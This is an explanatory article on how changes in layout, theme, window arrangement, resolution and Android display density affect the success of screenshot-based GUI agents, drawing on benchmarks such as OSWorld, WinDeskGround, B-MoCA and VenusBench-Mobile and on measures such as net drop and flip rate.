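# How changed layouts, themes and screen resolutions affect GUI agents

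## How screenshot agents work and how perturbation studies test them

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, meaning the windows, menus and buttons that people use. When a user asks it to book a train ticket or rename a folder, the agent works through the application one click or keystroke at a time. Many GUI agents are screenshot agents, which receive images of the screen and return clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Some agents also read an accessibility tree, a text list of the interface's elements that the browser or operating system provides.

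A program's appearance varies with the user's theme and text size, and changes when its publisher redesigns it. People adjust to such differences with little effort. Perturbation studies measure how well screenshot agents adjust by changing an interface's appearance but not its function, and comparing the agent's results before and after. Interpreting the results requires knowing at which step a change in appearance enters the agent's working cycle, and how much the results vary when the interface stays the same.

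### From screenshot to click

Screenshot agents run in a loop, which Anthropic describes in *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who connect its Claude models to a desktop. The developer's program sends the user's request to the model, the model replies with an action, and the program performs the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another action. The model receives information about the screen and acts on the computer only through the program.

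Each turn of the loop starts when the program captures the display as an image, say 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. If the image exceeds the model's pixel budget, the largest size it accepts, the image is shrunk to fit. Under the limits in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a 1920×1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456×819 for the company's standard models, while its high-resolution models take it at full size. The model divides the shrunken image into square patches of 28 by 28 pixels, here 52 across and 30 down. An encoder network turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model processes together with the request. A checkbox 20 pixels wide on the original screen is now about 15 pixels wide, roughly half the width of a patch, and the model has to give its position to within a few pixels.

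The model outputs an action and a position, such as a left click at (1092, 273), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the shrunken image. The real screen is larger, so the program multiplies both numbers by 1920/1456, about 1.32, and clicks at (1440, 360). Google's Gemini models give positions on a 1000×1000 grid whatever the shape of the screen, so (450, 120) on a 1440×900 screen becomes (648, 108). Screens with two physical pixels for each unit of the operating system's coordinates, such as Apple's Retina displays, need a further correction by a factor of two.

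Without this conversion, the click in the example would land 348 pixels to the left of the target and 87 pixels above it, even if the model had recognised the button correctly. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names this kind of mismatch as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. A study that finds worse clicking at higher resolutions therefore has to rule out a fault in its own program before attributing the errors to the model.

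A misplaced click can also cause errors in later actions. Current Claude models can return several actions in one reply, for instance a click on a search box, the text to type, and a request for a new screenshot. The program stops the batch if an action fails, but it doesn't count a click on the wrong spot as a failure, so the text goes to whichever field has the focus.

### Grounding and planning

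Suppose a user asks an agent to print a report on both sides of the paper. Planning means deciding which step to take next, such as opening the print dialog, unfolding the options, ticking "two-sided" or pressing Print. Grounding means finding the place on the screen that matches a description such as "the two-sided checkbox". An agent that presses Print without trying to tick "two-sided" has failed at planning, even if it clicks the button accurately. An agent that tries to tick "two-sided" but clicks "black and white" on the line below has failed at grounding. Either way the report comes out single-sided, so a checker that examines only the printout records the same failure.

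Published transcripts contain both kinds of error. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5 whose task was to make Times New Roman the default font. It opened the right sort of menu but set the font only for the open document, while the checker required a change to the word processor's global setting. The instruction allows either reading, so the failure is partly due to the task's wording. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models find elements on altered web pages, gives an example of the opposite error. Told to click "Notifications", the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the entry was in the left sidebar, just below "Privacy and data", but produced coordinates that pointed somewhere else.

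Written reasoning of this sort is the main evidence researchers have for telling a misplaced click from a mistaken idea of the target. Google's current models attach an "intent" to each click, such as "Click the search box to type the destination", and a researcher can compare it with where the click landed. Some failures are still hard to classify. One model in the tests by Wang and colleagues had to click the "First Name" text box and clicked the words "First Name" above it, which could be either kind of error. Anthropic mentions drop-down menus that the agent cannot find because the operating system draws them outside the area the screenshot captures.

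### The appearance changes

An appearance change alters how an interface looks and leaves what it can do unchanged. These are the ones that researchers use most.

| Change | What changes in the pixels | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relocated elements | Buttons, menus or toolbars sit at other coordinates, next to other neighbours | Labels, icons and what each element does |
| Dark or high-contrast theme | Colour and brightness almost everywhere; sometimes borders and icons | Wording, order and, mostly, positions |
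| Text size | Letters grow or shrink; lines wrap and push down what lies below them | Wording and order; often the icons |
| Display scaling (an operating system setting, often in dots per inch) | Everything on the desktop grows or shrinks, so fewer or more elements fit | The number of pixels on the screen |
| Window size | Content rearranges itself or runs past the edge of the window | The size of letters and buttons; the rest of the desktop |
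| Browser zoom | The page grows or shrinks as a whole | The browser's own toolbar and the desktop |
| Screen resolution | The screenshot has more or fewer pixels, and each element covers a smaller or larger share of it | The size of each element in screen pixels |

Display scaling, browser zoom and resolution all change a button's size in the image the model receives. Scaling and zoom redraw the button at another size. A higher resolution doesn't change the button's size in pixels, but the screenshot must be shrunk more to fit the pixel budget. By Anthropic's figures, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 screen shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280×720 copy. Two studies of "resolution" may therefore show the model targets of very different sizes.

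In practice, few of these changes affect only one thing. Halving a window's width, for example, may push the Save button out of the visible area or move it into an overflow menu, so the agent has to scroll or open the menu before it can click. The software can still do everything it did before, but the task now has an extra step, and the agent has to infer that a button it cannot see exists. Extra steps lower the success rate even when the agent recognizes elements as well as before. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and an eleven-step task about 57% of the time. Zooming out to 70% may let the agent avoid scrolling because more of the page fits on the screen, but it also makes every target smaller.

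Instructions can also become outdated. Anthropic advises developers to describe look-alike buttons by colour and position, as in "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right". After a change of theme or layout, that description may fit a different button or none, and the agent then fails because the researchers' change made the instructions wrong.

Researchers also change several things at once. Wang and colleagues made three altered versions of each web page: one at 70% zoom, one with text a fifth smaller (with a minimum of 11 pixels), and one with a randomly chosen visual style and reordered buttons. Because the third version changes both the style and the button order, a failure on it does not show which change caused it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues include a different time zone among the desktop changes they describe as purely cosmetic. This changes the clock on the screen and might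 change the right answer in any task that depends on today's date.

### Single clicks and whole tasks

A perturbation study can test single clicks on fixed screenshots or whole tasks in a running application. In a single-click test, the model receives one image and one instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and returns one position. Wang and colleagues built such a test from saved copies of real web pages. They loaded each page in a browser, applied the change, located the target's new rectangle, and captured the screenshot. They then reviewed the items by hand and dropped any with a wrong rectangle, an ambiguous instruction or a wildly unrealistic page in any of its four versions. This left 390 items, each in four matching versions, so a researcher can attribute a difference in score between versions to the change.

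A model can misread what the user wants even from one screenshot, so they are only nearly right to argue that every failure in such a test is a grounding failure, since no earlier step could have gone wrong. Their own catalogue of errors includes a model that had to click the button above a date but reasoned that the goal was to save the activity to the user's favourites, which nobody had asked for.

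A single-click test cannot show whether an agent would have recovered from a missed click. In a live application, a click on empty space often changes nothing, so the agent can notice the miss in the next screenshot and try again or ask for an enlarged view of the region. The test also cannot include changes that push the target out of sight, because the screenshot would then have no right answer. It is easy to run and control, but it measures only one component, so its scores can be higher or lower than the complete agent's performance in real use.

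Whole-task tests capture scrolling, hidden menus, repairs and knock-on errors. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests agents on clean and noisy versions of each task, using 42 kinds of interface noise. In its experiments, noise substantially altered the sequence of actions even in tasks that the agents still completed, which a pass/fail score alone would not show. When the final state is wrong, somebody has to go through the recording to find out whether the agent misunderstood the request, missed an element or chose a bad action. A running application also adds variation of its own.

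### Four measures and a worked example

The basic measure for whole tasks is the success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes. The basic measure for single clicks is the hit rate, the share of clicks that land inside the rectangle around the target. The net drop is the score on the original interface minus the score on the changed one, in percentage points, so a positive figure means the agent did worse on the changed interface. The flip rate is the share of matched items whose result changes, in either direction, when the interface changes.

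The last two can lead to very different conclusions about the same data. Suppose a model attempts ten clicks on an ordinary page and the same ten on a restyled version.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss | miss | miss |
| Restyled page | miss | miss | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss |

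The hit rate is 70% on both pages, so the net drop is zero. Items 1 and 2 turned from hits into misses, however, and items 8 and 9 from misses into hits. Four results out of ten changed, a flip rate of 40%. In general, with *n* matched items of which *L* are lost and *G* gained,

net drop = 100 × (*L* − *G*) / *n*

flip rate = 100 × (*L* + *G*) / *n*

The flip rate is therefore never smaller than the net drop, and the two are equal when every flip is a loss. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs, uses only *L* and *G*, so items whose result did not change don't affect it. An office that depends on items 1 and 2 would consider the restyled page broken, whatever the average.

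### Why the same agent varies from run to run

When an agent's result flips after the interface changes, the new appearance may not be the cause, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another with an identical interface. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how often this happens on OSWorld, a benchmark of about 360 tasks in real desktop applications. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, and about 36% in all ten. It solved the other 42% or so in some attempts but not others, so the result of any single run on those tasks was partly luck.

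Such tasks produce flips even when the interface stays the same. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.72, that is about 40%, the flip rate in the ten-item example. The effect is smaller on short tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, had four models attempt the same 278 tasks twice. Each model's overall pass rate differed by at most 1.4 points between attempts, but when the models used a set of browser tools, 2.5% to 9.0% of tasks flipped, depending on the model.

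The most obvious possible cause of inconsistent results between runs is the randomness with which a language model picks each next word. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness for three smaller models by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero and preventing other requests on the same server from affecting the computation. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still sometimes failed tasks they had solved in an earlier run. UI-TARS-1.5, for example, solved 29.0% of tasks in an average run but only 20.5% in all three.

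The rest of the variation has to come from the computer or from differences between runs that the controls missed. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) lists some possible sources on the computer. Even after a clean reset, the first screenshots of two runs can differ in the clock, notifications, cursor animation or font smoothing. Later, a window may load slightly more slowly or the focus may be in a different field. Each screenshot affects the next action, so a small early difference can grow. In one pair of runs, the first four steps were the same, the fifth differed, and the runs received opposite scores.

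Vague instructions add to this inconsistency between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what the checker would look for, the share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. They also found that results vary because an agent may choose a reliable strategy in one run and a fragile one in the next. Two rounds of advice drawn from earlier attempts raised GPT-5 further, to 65.1%, and Kimi to 42.4%, while Claude ended slightly below where it started. The advice relied on knowing which earlier attempts had passed, information that a user's own agent usually lacks.

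The same study includes a small perturbation experiment. The baseline was three runs on an unchanged desktop. For comparison, the researchers kept the first run and replaced the other two with runs on desktops that had a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone. One of these desktops also had different wallpaper. The share of tasks solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude, a statistically significant drop, and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, which was not significant. Kimi's share hardly changed. Claude's average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, but both averages include the shared first run, so the drop on the altered desktops alone was about four points. That is small compared with the nine-point gap on the unchanged desktop between Claude's average success and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs. Because the researchers changed several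 features at once, the effect of each one is unknown.

A perturbation study therefore needs matched items and repeated runs. The agent must face the same task in both versions of the interface, so that differences in difficulty between tasks aren't mistaken for effects of the theme or zoom. Researchers also run the agent repeatedly on the original interface to count how many outcomes flip between runs, and attribute only the flips above that baseline to the change in appearance. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs per agent and a one-point difference takes 36, while a ten-point difference might show in a single run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that these figures come from coding agents on the 500 tasks of a software-repair benchmark. OSWorld has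 fewer tasks, so detecting small effects of appearance there probably takes even more runs.

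## Moved, resized and overlapping windows in OSWorld and WinDeskGround

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included an early measurement of how agents perform when the windows on a desktop are not in their usual places. Its 369 tasks run on a virtual computer with Ubuntu Linux and real applications such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as an open document, and a script checks the result after the agent stops. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before solved about 72% of them, while the best agent at the time solved 12%.

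### The window test of 2024

Xie and colleagues tested robustness by disturbing the windows at the start of 28 of the tasks. They moved a window, shrank it to its minimum size, or cluttered the screen by opening and maximising unrelated programs.

The agent ran on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. It used an input format called Set-of-Mark, in which a program uses element positions from the accessibility tree to draw a numbered box around each element on the screenshot. The model also receives a text list of the numbered elements. It answers with a number, which the program converts into a position on the screen. The agent received its three most recent observations and actions, and had at most 15 steps per task.

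| Desktop at the start | Success rate | Net drop (points) | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50.8% | | 14 of 28 tasks |
| Window moved | 36.5% | 14.3 | 10 of 28 |
| Unrelated programs maximised | 25.4% | 25.4 | 7 of 28 |
| Window at minimum size | 15.0% | 35.8 | 4 of 28 |

The task counts are approximate because the checker sometimes gives partial credit. Compared with the unaltered desktop, the agent lost 28% of its successes when the window moved, 50% with the clutter and 70% with the smallest window. Xie and colleagues report drops of over 60% to 80%, which is more than the success rates show.

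Xie and colleagues attribute the failures to poor planning. The agents could switch between windows to some degree, but they did not maximise a shrunken window before continuing, and got stuck on other things. This explanation is plausible because the numbered boxes in the input move with the window, so the agent never had to work out new coordinates for a relocated button. Maximising a window also uses up one of the 15 steps. Xie and colleagues do not count how many of the failures followed this pattern, so their explanation rests only on observations from transcripts.

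The same study also examined 550 failed runs from several input settings and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often when the agent's own comments contained a correct plan. Grounding was therefore a common weakness of these agents, but the window test mostly bypassed it by using numbered boxes.

### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Xie and colleagues chose the 28 tasks from those on which their agents did relatively well, rather than at random. The same GPT-4V agent scored 50.8% on these tasks but only 11.8% on the whole benchmark. This selection makes sense because a task that the agent never solves cannot show a drop. But it also makes regression to the mean likely, because some of the high scores are due to luck and the next attempt will tend to be worse even if nothing has changed.

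If an agent has a one-in-five chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it will solve about 20 on the first run. If researchers then rerun only those 20 on an identical desktop, the success rate will fall from 100% to about 20%.

The bias in OSWorld must be milder than this. The agent failed about half of the selected tasks in the reported baseline, so Xie and colleagues cannot simply have kept the successes of that run. The bias would be smaller still if they selected tasks by the results of several agents, but the only criterion they give is good performance. They also do not describe a second run of the 28 tasks on unaltered desktops, which would have measured the bias directly. The agent's temperature was 1.0, so it could well have scored lower in a second run.

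All three changes were tested on the same tasks, so task selection cannot explain why their effects differ. If the agent's true success rate on unaltered desktops was only 36.5%, moving the windows did not lower it, but shrinking them still lowered it by 21 points.

The small number of tasks also limits the evidence. If each rate comes from one run of the 28 tasks, the agent completed four fewer tasks when the windows were moved. Even if it lost four and gained none, McNemar's test gives a one in eight probability that an agent unaffected by the change would produce a result this one-sided. The agent completed ten fewer tasks when the windows were shrunk, and the probability is about 3% or less for every combination of gains and losses that fits the totals. For the cluttered screens it is between 2% and 19%, depending on how many tasks changed outcome in each direction. The OSWorld test is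 therefore good evidence that very small windows hurt this agent's performance, weaker evidence that clutter did, and almost no evidence that moving a window did.

The figures also describe an agent from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 70% on OSWorld in 2026 experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, which made cosmetic changes to the desktop but did not alter the windows. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did alter them. It applied nine disturbances to each of the 369 tasks, giving 3,321 test cases. One disturbance fills the desktop with overlapping applications, and another minimises an application while the agent is working. The other seven include pop-ups and a lost network connection.

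Sun and colleagues report substantial drops for the UI-TARS models, a family of open models trained to operate interfaces, and give examples from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. With several applications open, the agent sometimes acted in the wrong window. When its window disappeared, it assumed its own last action was the cause. In both cases, the agent lost track of the state of its windows rather than clicking slightly off target. GPT-4V had lost track of its windows in much the same way two years earlier.

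### Covered targets and moved targets

Moving a window changes the coordinates of the elements inside it but not their appearance, so an agent that recognises a Save button by how it looks can still find it. Only remembered positions, and instructions that mention a position, become wrong.

When another window covers a button, the button doesn't appear in the screenshot, so the agent cannot find it by searching the image. It has to reveal the button first, for example by clicking on the taskbar or dragging the upper window aside. Shrinking a window can also hide a button, even when no other window covers it.

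The two changes that hurt performance most in OSWorld both removed information in this way. Maximised programs could hide the task's window completely, and shrinking the window to its minimum size left little room for its contents. A moved window loses information only if part of it slides off the screen or under another window. The order of the three results fits this explanation, but 28 tasks are too few to confirm it.

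A desktop screenshot does not show the covered parts of a window, but the computer still holds their contents. *OpenGCUA* (2026), which deals with agents that work on a user's own computer, gives the example of an agent that needs to inspect a product page in a background tab. A desktop screenshot may show an unrelated login page, but an image of that tab, or its accessibility tree, would provide the product page's contents. The agent may still have to bring the window forward because it may not be able to carry out every action in the background.

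### WinDeskGround: overlap, clutter and look-alikes

*WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) introduces a test that lets researchers set how much of a window is covered. The team collected 585 screenshots of single windows on a Windows computer, from nine kinds of software including browsers, office programs and games. A program detected the interactive elements, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B described a selection of them. This produced 1,356 pairs, each with an instruction and its target.

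To make a scene, their generator pastes the target's window onto the standard Windows 11 wallpaper and adds other windows around it. It puts each type of application roughly where people keep it, with browsers near the centre and chat programs towards the lower right. Three settings control the difficulty:

- the number of windows on the desktop
- the share of the target that remains visible, which the generator verifies pixel by pixel
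- the similarity of competing elements, which it raises by adding windows with near-copies of the target, such as a second "Login" button

WinDeskGround is a single-click test, so the model has no chance to move a window out of the way.

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models trained to find interface elements: SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI-G1. They first varied one setting at a time. Adding windows, up to 12, had little effect. UGround, UI-TARS and InfiGUI kept hit rates of 70% to 80%, OS-Atlas stayed around 50% and SeeClick below 20%. Covering the target reduced hit rates far more. The three strongest models scored above 75% with the target in full view and below 20% when only 30% to 50% of it was visible.

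Look-alike windows made almost no difference, partly because the generator placed them behind the target's window, so the correct button was always in front. Zhao and colleagues did this to separate the effect of similarity from that of covering, and acknowledge that it may understate the difficulty of real desktops.

Two errors by UGround illustrate these failures. When asked to click "Paste" in a menu partly covered by another window, the model chose a fully visible icon elsewhere, although part of the word and half of the Paste icon were still showing. When asked to click the "Like" button in a video player in the foreground, it clicked an identical thumbs-up icon in the background.

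### Accuracy at each level of difficulty

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues raised all three settings together across five levels. They also checked how many generated scenes had a correct rectangle around the target and how many had more than one valid answer.

| Level | Windows | Visible share of target | Similarity setting | Correct target rectangle | More than one valid target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
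| L1 | 2–4 | 100% | 1 | 99.0% | 4.6% |
| L2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 2 | 98.4% | 7.2% |
| L3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 3 | 97.4% | 9.4% |
| L4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 4 | 91.6% | 11.6% |
| L5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 5 | 79.6% | 15.4% |

All five models did much worse at L3, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a busy workflow, than on a single window.

| Model | Single window | L3 |
|---|---|---|
| InfiGUI-G1 | above 80% | 44.9% |
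| UGround | above 80% | 42.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | above 80% | 40.2% |
| OS-Atlas | about 55% | 28.1% |
| SeeClick | about 25% | 4.5% |

At L2, the level meant to resemble common use, InfiGUI reached 61.6% and UI-TARS 59.8%. At L4, the best model, InfiGUI, reached only 21.4%. At L5, InfiGUI and UI-TARS hit 10% to 11% of targets and UGround hit 7.1%. Every level changes three settings at once, so these figures can't separate their effects, but the results from changing one setting at a time suggest that covering the target is the main cause of the errors. Look-alikes probably matter more here than they did alone, because a model that can't see all of its target may be more likely to choose a fully visible copy.

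Some of the drop at L5 comes from errors in the test. About a fifth of the target rectangles are wrong, and a model that clicks a second valid target is also marked wrong. If these two defects never occurred in the same scene, they would affect about 36% of L5. That considerably lowers the score a perfect model could get, but not nearly enough to explain hit rates of 10%. At L3, almost all the rectangles are correct, and the strongest models still lose more than 35 points.

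Human results on the clicking task would help interpret the hardest scenes, but Zhao and colleagues only had people judge the instructions and rectangles. They covered at most 70% of the target because people became inconsistent beyond that point, so L5 may be hard for people too.

The ranking of the leading models deserves little weight. InfiGUI appeared stronger in advanced tools such as PowerShell, scoring 28.6% at L3 while UGround and UI-TARS each scored 14.3%, but the difference is six hits against three in 21 scenes.

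### Training on crowded desktops

Models can learn to handle some of these window changes. In *DeskForge*, Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues (2026) ran real Linux applications together in varied and partly overlapping windows. They trained four models on 200,000 single-click examples from these desktops and tested them on scenes held back from training. Their scoring accepts a click only if it lands on the exposed part of the target, whereas WinDeskGround's formula tests whether it falls inside one rectangle.

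Training raised the hit rate of Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, from 76.3% to 87.5%, averaged over four kinds of unfamiliar scene. The gain was 9.7 points with one application on the screen and 14.3 with four or more. It was also larger when other windows hid up to 35% of the target (13.7 points) than when the target was in full view (10.9 points).

In DeskForge, the original model's hit rate fell steadily as the number of applications increased, while results in WinDeskGround stayed flat as clutter increased. Zhao and colleagues added windows while keeping the target's visibility constant. Gurbuz and colleagues grouped their scenes by the number of applications, and scenes with more applications may also have more covered targets and smaller windows. The decline in DeskForge therefore doesn't show that extra windows are harmful when they cover nothing.

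Gurbuz and colleagues also tested whether better clicking leads to more finished tasks. They kept the same larger model as the planner, which described each target in words, and changed only the small model that turned those descriptions into positions. With the trained version of Qwen3.5-4B, the agent solved 50 of 119 tasks on one set of browser applications, up from 31, and 15 of 100 on another, up from 3. Since the planner didn't change, poor grounding must have caused many of the original failures. Most tasks still failed after training, and all of them took place in a browser, where agents rarely face the overlapping windows used in training.

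## Device size, display density and dark mode on Android in B-MoCA

On a phone, one application usually fills the whole screen, so agents seldom face the covered buttons that made crowded desktops hard. But phones vary because their owners choose different device sizes, home screen layouts, text sizes and light or dark themes. In *B-MoCA*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 131 everyday tasks and prepared 45 configurations of an Android device to run them on.

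The tasks run on an emulated phone. The shortest, such as opening the calculator, allow four steps. The longest allows 19, and the agent must turn off one part of the Wikipedia app's feed, enlarge the text to 180% and return to the feed. A script checks the system log, the app's stored data or the properties of on-screen elements to decide whether the agent succeeded.

### How the configurations differ

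Lee and colleagues saved each configuration as a snapshot of a virtual device, with 35 for training agents and 10 for testing them. All the training configurations use the Pixel 3. The test configurations add three other phones (the Pixel 4, Pixel 4 XL and Pixel 6) and a tablet.

| Factor | How Lee and colleagues set it |
|---|---|
| Icon and text size | Three values of dots per inch (DPI) for each device |
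| Icon placement | Random positions on the home screen |
| Wallpaper | One of 13 photographs |
| Dark theme | Android's own setting, which turns the white background of the app list black, for example |
| Device | One of the five models |

B-MoCA also changed the language and region. When only the language changed, an agent built on GPT-4o performed fairly well, better in French than in Korean.

### Why a higher density rearranges the screen

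DPI is Android's form of display scaling. Apps give the sizes of their elements in density-independent units, and the system converts these into pixels:

pixels = units × DPI / 160

Measured in these units, the screen shrinks when the DPI rises.

A phone with 1080×2160 pixels at 440 DPI has a screen 393 density-independent pixels (dp) wide. A list row 72 dp high takes up 198 pixels, so almost eleven rows fit. At 540 DPI, the same screen is only 320 dp wide and the row takes up 243 pixels, so fewer than nine fit. Four buttons of 88 dp each need 352 dp, so they fit side by side at 440 DPI but not at 540. The app has to wrap them onto a second line, shrink them, or move one into a menu. The home screen may also hold fewer icons, with the rest moved to another page.

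When the density rises, the system lays the app out again for a smaller space, which can change the order of elements and which ones are next to each other. Enlarging a photograph of the screen would only push its edges out of the frame. Lee and colleagues give the example of the clock app, where the dial for setting an alarm is round in one configuration and rectangular in another, and is operated differently. The app can still set the same alarm, but an agent that has learned the sequence of taps for the round dial needs a different sequence for the rectangular one.

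By the same formula, a larger device such as a tablet has more units. Many apps switch to a separate layout once the screen is about 600 units wide, such as one with the list of messages on the left and the open message on the right.

### What each agent received

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of agent, which differ in how much of a configuration they can perceive at all.

| Agent | Model | Input | Usual way of tapping |
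|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 70B | Numbered list of the elements on the screen | Gives an element's number |
| Text and image | GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same list and a screenshot of 256×512 pixels | Gives an element's number |
| Fine-tuned text model | Llama 3 8B, trained on human demonstrations | The same list | Gives an element's number |
| Image imitator | A small image network joined to a text encoder, trained on human demonstrations | A screenshot of 128×256 pixels | Picks one of 378 fixed points on the screen |

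The numbered list comes from Android's view hierarchy, the phone's equivalent of an accessibility tree. It gives each element's type, label and state but no colours, so a text-only agent cannot notice a new wallpaper or a dark theme. Changing the display density affects such an agent only by altering which elements are in the list and how the app arranges them. The agent also doesn't have to work out screen coordinates, because it answers with an element's number, as GPT-4V does in OSWorld's window test.

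Both kinds of trained agent learned by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce the action a person took in the same situation. The researchers recorded 210 demonstrations, one for each of six harder tasks in each of the 35 training configurations.

### Success rates of the language models

The first experiment ran the text-only agents on all 131 tasks in three test configurations. The standard configuration had every app the tasks need on the home screen. The second changed the icons' positions and sizes, and the third also changed the wallpaper and set the language to Korean.

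| Agent | Standard | Icons and size changed | Icons, size, wallpaper and language changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 48.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

GPT-4o solved about 73 tasks on the standard device configuration, 64 on the second and 56 on the third. Llama had the largest drop, a net 17.6 points on the second configuration, or almost half its successes. The wallpaper cannot have contributed to any of these losses, since none of the three agents saw it.

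The standard errors over three runs are below two points, but they only measure how much an agent varies on one device. Each column uses a single arrangement of icons, and another random arrangement might keep more or fewer of the needed apps on the home screen and give quite different rates.

When the Wikipedia app was missing from the home screen, the GPT-4o agent tried to open it by tapping the Walmart icon. It should have opened the full list of apps, but that takes at least one extra step, and the simplest tasks allow only four steps. This resembles the window test in OSWorld, where hiding things hurt the agent's performance more than moving them.

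In a second experiment, on the six harder tasks, Lee and colleagues tested whether adding a screenshot to the text list helps. The screenshot lowered GPT-4o's average from 41% to 33%, and from 49% to 39% when the instructions included three worked examples. Lee and colleagues suspect that phone screens were unfamiliar to the model or that the longer input distracted it.

Image size may also matter. GPT-4o and Gemini received images 256 pixels wide, about 24% of the width of a 1080-pixel-wide screen, and the image imitator received images at 12%. In *MobiFlow* (2026), which tested three newer models on 1080×2400 phone screenshots, completion rates fell sharply for all of them once the scale dropped below 20%. B-MoCA's results are therefore weak evidence of how current screenshot agents, which receive much larger images, handle a change of density or theme.

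### One factor at a time

Five other configurations each made one change to the standard one: different icon placement, a smaller DPI, a larger DPI, French as the language, or Korean as the language. The agent was again GPT-4o, given only the text list. Moving the icons lowered its success rate the most, because the agent had to search for apps. A larger DPI reduced success more than a smaller one.

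The effect of density must come from the rearranged layout, because this agent never saw the screen and so could not have been misled by blurred small letters or misjudged coordinates. Lists show fewer items and leave more out of reach, and controls such as the clock dial work differently. An agent that reads screenshots would face the same rearrangement and also elements of an unfamiliar size. A larger DPI might partly make up for this by making each target easier to hit, but that would not help a text-only agent.

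B-MoCA never varied wallpaper, dark theme or device model on its own, so its experiments give no separate figure for the effect of any of them. The icon test also combined two changes, because it altered both where the icons were and whether the needed ones were on the first screen. Only the first is strictly a change of position.

### Trained agents on unfamiliar devices

The agents trained on demonstrations show the widest performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar devices. When opening the "add a language" page in the settings, the agent trained to imitate demonstrations from screen images succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in the training configurations but fewer than 60% in the test configurations. In testing, it succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the six tasks and outperformed GPT-4o on some of them. It failed mostly where an unseen device greatly changed the screen's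 appearance.

The way the agent taps may explain this. Its 378 points form a 14 by 27 grid, so on a Pixel 3 they lie about 80 pixels apart. If the list described above starts at the top of the screen, raising the density from 440 to 540 DPI moves the middle of its fifth row down by about 200 pixels, more than two grid steps. The agent picks a point without first naming the element and locating it, so it must have learned the right point for each layout. A tablet requires points that it never saw a person use.

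The gap is not a net drop in the sense used for matched interfaces, because the agent had seen demonstrations of the same tasks on the same training snapshots. Part of its 90% may come from remembering particular screens. The test configurations also differ from the training ones in several factors at once, including three languages and regions that appear only in the test set.

Llama 3 8B, trained on the same demonstrations in text form, failed on the tablet and in Korean, but it often failed on the training devices too. It accurately predicted the human's next action on recorded steps, but in a live session it could not recover after a mistake took it to a screen that wasn't in the demonstrations. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on a single configuration learned to call an emergency number on that configuration, but failed at the same task on a slightly different one.

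Lee and colleagues also varied how many configurations the image imitator trained on. The share of test attempts in which it solved the language task rose from 23% with seven configurations to 53% with all 35. They take this as evidence that training on varied devices helps. But the number of demonstrations also rose, from 42 to 210, so the improvement may come partly from the extra training data.

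### Tablets and dark themes in newer benchmarks

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests dark theme and device size separately, which B-MoCA does not. Its agents receive only screenshots. The main part has 149 tasks on a 1080×2400-pixel phone in light mode. To test stability, Gong and colleagues selected 20 representative tasks and made four variants of each. One variant uses a dark theme, and another uses a 2560×1600-pixel tablet in landscape orientation. The other two keep the original screen and reword the instruction, once in English and once in Chinese.

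| Agent | Original | Dark theme | Tablet | Solved in all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-72B | 15% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 (uses GUI-Owl-7B) | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 25% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
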